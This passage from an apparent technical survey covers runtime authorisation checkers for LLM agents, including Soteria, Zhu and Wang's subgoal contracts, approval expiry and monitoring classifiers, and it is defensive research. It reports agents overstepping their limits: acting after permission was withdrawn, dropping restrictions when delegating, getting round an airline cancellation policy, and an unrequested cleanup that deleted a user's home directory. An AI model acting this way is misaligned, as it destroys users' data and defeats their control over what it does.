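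A formula can also settle a question that the policy leaves open. In one airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since the policy allows customers to cancel business flights. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but their specification only requires an earlier lookup that shows a business cabin. If the agent had checked the flown status and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, the monitor would have allowed the cancellation.

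*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) lists 17 ambiguities in the airline and retail policies, including whether "business flight" covers a flight that the customer upgraded after booking. The next version of the benchmark revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the policy text unchanged. A verifier can apply either reading consistently, but the company has to choose which one.

### Sub-plans and HTN methods

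A sub-plan resembles a compound task together with its methods. Both name a standard procedure, hide its details from the level above and let a planner reuse it, but they restrict different things.

| | HTN hierarchy | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between alternatives | The planner picks a method | Guards pick a branch after a tool returns its result |
| Source of actions | Methods only | Sub-plans, or any tool that the model adds |
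| Description of a task | None required | A precondition and a postcondition |
| Repetition | Recursive methods | No cycles |
| Data | Facts that are true or false | Numbers, text, lists and the origin of values |

Soteria is better suited than standard HTN planning to tools with unpredictable results. In standard HTN planning, an action has fixed effects, so a flown-status check with two possible answers needs an extension of the formalism. But Soteria's library doesn't limit what a plan may contain. A parent plan can call tools directly, and unlike HTN plan verification, Soteria doesn't check whether the company has approved that combination of steps.

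HTN theory could also reveal changes that a sub-plan's contract leaves out, by inferring the sub-plan's possible effects from its tools.

The table of states from the check on Reports could serve as an additional contract for rules that span sub-plans. The transfer rule needs only three states besides "broken". In the next table, Compensate looks up a reservation, while Cancel looks it up and then checks the flown status.

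| State of the rule | After Compensate | After Cancel | After a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no lookup | unchecked | checked | no lookup |
| unchecked | unchecked | checked | broken |
| checked | checked | checked | checked |

With this table, the verifier can reject Compensate followed by a transfer without examining the calls inside Compensate. It can also accept Cancel followed by a transfer.

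If parent plans could use only sub-plans and tools listed in the hierarchy's methods, the same calculation could check every possible parent plan in advance. This would work for rules that a finite automaton can track. Rules that compare reservation IDs are harder, because an automaton would need to remember which reservations the agent has checked, and their number has no fixed limit. Soteria's separate proof for each plan is still useful for those rules.

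## Authorising subgoals that an agent creates while it runs

Soteria checks each new plan from an empty log, so its proofs can't depend on what the agent did under an earlier plan. Zhu and Wang propose a checker that keeps this history. An agent must ask permission to create, replace or delegate a subgoal, and the checker compares the proposed subgoal with the task the user originally approved. It then checks every action again just before the action runs.

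### A deployment without a review

Suppose an agent has to diagnose a failed software deployment. It may select a version that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and route production traffic to that version. Production traffic must not reach unreviewed code, so the agent complies if it takes these actions in that order but breaks the rule if it skips the review.

The two runs diverge when the agent replans after `select`. In the safe run, it adds a subgoal for the review. In the unsafe run, it replaces its goal with one that omits the review and counts as complete when "production responds". A list of permitted actions doesn't help, because it has to contain both `select` and `route`.

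The general lemma, that a checker which sees only the name of the current action can't be both safe and permissive, can be proved with two actions, a and b. Each is harmless alone, but a followed by b is forbidden. The checker receives the same input, b, whether or not a has already run. If it allows b, it allows the forbidden sequence, and if it blocks b, it also stops a harmless run that consists of b alone.

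Security researchers have long solved this problem with monitors that track past actions. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterises the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching an execution, and introduces automata for specifying them. These policies are all safety properties, and include access rules that depend on past actions (Basin et al., 2012).

As with send in Report, a precondition on route could enforce the rule without any history, but it would not stop the unsafe run until just before its last step. Zhu and Wang's checker stops the run earlier, when the agent proposes the goal without the review.

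### The root contract and its subgoals

The user approves a root contract that lists the permitted action sequences, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may use, the obligations it must meet (such as recording a review) and the condition for completing the task. A language model may draft the contract, but it takes effect only when the user or a trusted service approves it. The agent cannot expand its authority through anything it writes in prose.

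Subgoals form a graph below this contract. Each has one parent, its own resources, obligations and completion condition, and a set of action sequences that may still follow. When the agent proposes a change, the main requirement is

K_Δ ⊆ K_p ∩ t⁻¹L_C.

Here K_Δ is the set of action sequences that could follow the change, including the parent's remaining work, and K_p is the set that the parent goal allows. L_C is the set that the contract permits, t is the sequence of actions already executed, and t⁻¹L_C is the set of sequences that the contract still permits after t. The new subgoal must therefore lead only to sequences that both the parent goal and the contract allow.

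For example, suppose a contract permits both "collect, redact, send" and "collect, redact, redact, send". The current goal, Report, allows only the first, and collect has already run.

| Proposed continuation | Within the contract? | Within Report? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| redact, send | yes | yes | allow |
| redact, redact, send | yes | no | deny |
| send | no | no | deny |

The agent can still get a second redaction by asking to replace Report itself. The checker would then compare the replacement with the goal above Report, which may allow more than Report does.

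Each request must also carry evidence for several other conditions.

| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The request identifies the exact change and the version of the parent goal | Using one approval for a different change |
| Every new goal has an active parent under the same contract | Borrowing authority from another task |
| No proposed sequence reaches a forbidden state or breaks a condition that must hold throughout, even if it stops halfway | Causing harm before the subgoal is complete |
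| Resources stay within those of the parent and the contract | Widening access from one account to all accounts |
| An obligation disappears only with evidence that the agent has met it | Dropping the review |
| Completing the subgoals and the remaining work achieves the parent goal | Settling for "production responds" |
| All version numbers are current | Relying on an outdated approval |

The checker returns one of four verdicts.

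| Verdict | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Every condition holds | The subgoal becomes active |
| Deny | The checker has found a definite violation | The agent must propose something else |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, or the case exceeds the checker's limits | The change stays blocked until the evidence improves |
| Reauthorise | The policy or a relevant fact has changed | The change needs a new check against current information |

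Even after an "allow" decision, the agent has to reserve each action before running it. The checker grants the reservation only if the action comes next in an allowed sequence and the approval is still current. The reservation works once, and only for that exact action. If an agent has approval to collect, redact and send, in that order, but tries to send first, the checker refuses the reservation.

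The checker therefore doesn't need to trust the agent to follow its declared plan. This is useful because agents often depart from their plans, as Oota and colleagues found. But each departure needs a new request, so an agent that improvises a lot would spend much of its time asking for permission.

### Approvals that expire

An approval records the versions of the contract, the policy, the goal graph and the relevant facts. If someone changes the policy or a relevant fact from outside, the whole task pauses until a new check succeeds.

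In the earlier example of the undone redaction, a synchronisation program restores an old file just before the agent sends it. If a trusted monitor reports the change, the approval for send expires, and a new check starts from the state {file, personal} and denies the action. If nobody reports the change, the approval still looks current, just as a method's precondition can stop holding without anyone noticing. The email tool therefore still needs to test the file itself.

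Expired and mismatched approvals have caused security flaws in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 advisories for flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running an approved program with different arguments. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

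Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. The instructions allowed agents to modify a service only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised action.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
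|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests.)

The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol reliably used the status tool, which supports putting the check outside the agent. Task success is also a poor substitute for authorisation. In a separate test on τ-bench tasks, the benchmark's scorer gave full credit for changes made after the owner had withdrawn permission, because it compares only the contents of the database.

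A single approval must also meet all the conditions. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and its owner grants approval 4 for that version, then revokes it. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8 finds approval 3 for the first check and approval 4 for the second, although no live approval covers version 8. Zhu and Wang's checker avoids this mistake by requiring a single record to match all the current versions.

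An approval's expiry is harder to enforce when one service manages approvals and another carries out the action. In one of Santos-Grueiro's designs, the approval service issues a single-use reservation with a time limit, and the second service uses it up in the same step as the action. If the owner withdraws permission after the reservation is issued, the action may still go ahead until the reservation expires. For a withdrawal to take effect immediately, the two services must coordinate on each action.

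*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to the agent itself by reducing or changing its authority when the evidence for trusting it changes.

### What the safety theorem covers

Zhu and Wang prove that, under eight assumptions, the root contract permits every sequence of actions that the agent executes. No action that the checker allows leads to a forbidden state in the model or runs on an expired approval. Subgoals can't gain resources beyond the contract or drop an obligation that the agent hasn't met.

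The proof is by induction. At the start, every sequence that the contract allows is safe. A new subgoal must stay within those sequences, so it adds no unsafe ones. When an action runs, the checker removes it from the front of the remaining sequences, and the rest of a safe sequence is still safe from the new state.

The assumptions carry much of the weight:

- Every action that the contract is meant to control passes through the checker.
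- The action that runs is exactly the one that the checker examined.
- The model covers everything these actions can do, and its observations are correct.
- Each goal's set of sequences covers everything that the goal may lead to in the model.
- The checker tests the evidence correctly.
- Version changes, approvals and actions take place in one consistent order, with no gap between the final check and the action.
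- The initial goal is safe and matches the contract.
- There is one user and one root contract.

Accidents with OpenAI's coding agent Codex in July 2026 show how hard these assumptions are to meet. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish said that the agent finished its task, began a cleanup he hadn't requested, and passed a wrong path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the handful of such reports most often involved a model that had full access without a sandbox, tried to redefine the variable for the home directory, and deleted the real directory by mistake.

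A root contract limited to the project folder would rule out a subgoal to clean up the home directory. But the checker can enforce this only if a program correctly identifies the files each shell command will affect. If that program misreads the variable, the checker may approve a command as deleting a temporary folder when it actually deletes the home directory. If the agent has another way to run commands, the theorem doesn't apply.

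A second theorem shows that if the agent completes all the required subgoals with valid evidence and meets every obligation, the final state satisfies the user's completion condition. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a plan that meets these conditions or ever finish.

For finite domains, Zhu and Wang give an exact decision procedure:

1. Check that the request fits the goal graph and the contract. If it doesn't, deny it.
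2. Compare the version numbers. If any is out of date, return "reauthorise".
3. List every order in which the proposed and remaining work could run, with every state along the way.
4. Deny the change if any sequence leaves the permitted set, reaches a forbidden state or breaks a condition that must hold throughout.
5. Check resources, obligations and completion conditions, and deny the change if any of these checks fails.
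6. Otherwise, allow it.

The procedure always ends, and it allows a change exactly when all the conditions hold. No such procedure works for every hierarchy with unlimited recursion. If a developer instead checks a simpler but larger set of sequences, the verdict is "indeterminate" when the check finds a violation that may not be real.

### Tests on matched cases

Zhu and Wang built 48 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair share the same contract, starting state and available actions, but in one the agent stays within the task and in the other it drifts outside it. Half of the pairs take their task structure and vocabulary from four public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench. Removing differences in wording leaves 25 distinct structures.

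All six checkers in the comparison completed all 48 benign cases. The table shows what happened in the 48 drifted ones.

| Checker | Not detected | Detected only afterwards | Stopped in time | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 44 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Actions and resources listed for each goal | 39 | 0 | 9 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 39 | 0 | 9 | 33 |
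| Final state | 11 | 33 | 4 | 33 |
| History and all proposed sequences | 11 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Full authorisation of subgoals | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

Full authorisation denied 38 of the drifted changes before any protected action ran. In five more cases, it let the permitted first steps run and then blocked an action that came in the wrong order. The last five needed reauthorisation because a version had changed.

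The checker that used the history and all proposed sequences is the most informative comparison. It prevented every forbidden state but allowed 11 violations. Five used resources outside the subgoal's limits, five relied on outdated approvals, and one joined subgoals without complete evidence. Zhu and Wang had not given this checker the information it needed to detect these violations. The result therefore shows that sequences of actions don't capture every rule in the contract, but it isn't evidence that full authorisation would prevent more forbidden states.

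The perfect score is also weak evidence of how often the method would work in practice, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the expected verdicts. No language model proposed the subgoals. The tests start with a request already in the right format, so they don't measure how often an agent would make valid requests or how well it would recover from a denial.

Zhu and Wang looked for errors in the protocol by exploring a small model of it, with 340 states and 419 transitions, and found no violation. They also made 13 versions, each with one safeguard missing or weakened, and found a counterexample for every version. This is good evidence that the safeguards matter, though only within the limits of the model.

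Another test sent 32 cases, comprising 258 calls, through the tool-calling code of AgentDojo and τ-bench. Every verdict matched the original result. This shows that the checker can be connected to existing software, but the agents in those benchmarks didn't have to complete any tasks, because the calls sent prepared operations to a local test service.

The checks were fast on an Apple M4 Max, taking a median of 0.08 milliseconds for a new subgoal and 0.02 milliseconds to authorise an action. In a separate study of 129 artificial configurations, the median rose from 0.17 to 23.5 milliseconds as the number of possible sequences increased from 4 to 256. These times come from one computer and exclude setup, the language model and network delays, so they don't measure performance in production.

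### From trusted methods to an untrusted planner

Zhu and Wang take from hierarchical planning the idea that subgoals should refine a larger task. Their conditions on completion resemble ChatHTN's verifier tasks, and their conditions that must hold throughout a subgoal resemble "between" constraints. The main difference is that authority in HTN planning comes from methods that trusted people write, whereas Zhu and Wang let the agent invent any decomposition whose possible action sequences stay within the contract.

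This makes the check closer to proving a whole hierarchy safe than to verifying a single plan. If a company requires an approved procedure, the contract can permit only the sequences that the procedure produces. A developer could generate these sequences from an HTN hierarchy if the hierarchy allows only finitely many plans.

Agents need separate permission to carry out two approved subgoals at the same time, because each change to the goal graph makes earlier approvals out of date. The agent has to request a join, and the checker then examines every permitted interleaving. For two parallel Reports on the same file, the checker would find that 2 of the 20 interleavings send personal data, so it would deny the join.

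There is good evidence that delegation needs its own check. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. Single agents performed a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% for systems in which supervising agents delegated the work. The delegating systems' rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff.

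Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives one reason a sub-agent can't easily tell when the user hasn't authorised its task. The main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised to the sub-agent. Claude Code therefore runs a classifier, itself a language model, when the main agent delegates a task and again when the sub-agent returns its results.

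But narrowing permissions at every level can block useful work. Xu and colleagues compared two defences. The first checked every action against a policy derived from the user's original request. It reduced reserved actions in every model configuration, blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed task completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. The second passed a policy from agent to agent, and each agent could only keep or narrow it. This eliminated reserved actions but blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, because delegating agents didn't predict what later agents would need.

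Zhu and Wang's inclusion condition combines both approaches by requiring a subgoal to fit both its parent and the root contract, so it could cause the same excessive narrowing. An agent can recover by replacing a subgoal that is too narrow, but only if it recognises the problem and the parent goal is broad enough. The 48 benign cases don't test this, because their subgoals were written to fit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends both narrower permissions at each handoff and a new check before every privileged action, so excessive narrowing matters beyond Zhu and Wang's proposal.

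### The price of a finite contract

Before the checker can work, someone has to list the possible actions, describe their effects and define the permitted sequences. This is feasible for refunds or deployments, where the same procedures recur. For an open-ended request, the user may not know which files the agent will need or how many steps it will take.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a looser contract for this reason. It specifies permitted types of effect, operations, and the objects or recipients they may involve, without listing sequences in advance. This is easier to write, but the contract has no field for the order of actions, so by itself it couldn't distinguish the deployment with a review from the one without.

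The method is also limited because it enumerates interleavings, whose number grows as quickly as it did for the parallel Reports. Four Reports with three actions each can be interleaved in 369,600 ways. Zhu and Wang's program stops at 4,096 combined sequences and keeps at most 256 for a single goal, so it would return "indeterminate" for four parallel Reports even if each used its own file and no order could cause harm. Larger systems would need methods that avoid examining equivalent orders separately.

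Blocking whenever evidence is incomplete protects against unsafe actions, but it also lets a faulty sensor or a stream of invalid requests stop the agent. Suspending a task can also be harmful, for instance if the agent has shut down a service and needs permission to restart it. In such cases, the contract should include a safe way to stop, and the agent needs permission to use it before shutting down the service.

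Sending every blocked request to a person is unlikely to work well. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of plans. This suggests people pay more attention to plans, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

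A learned classifier avoids both the finite vocabulary and the constant prompts. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, however, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A root contract specifies in advance whether the user consents to the actions it covers, so a developer could use one for irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, and the classifier for the rest.
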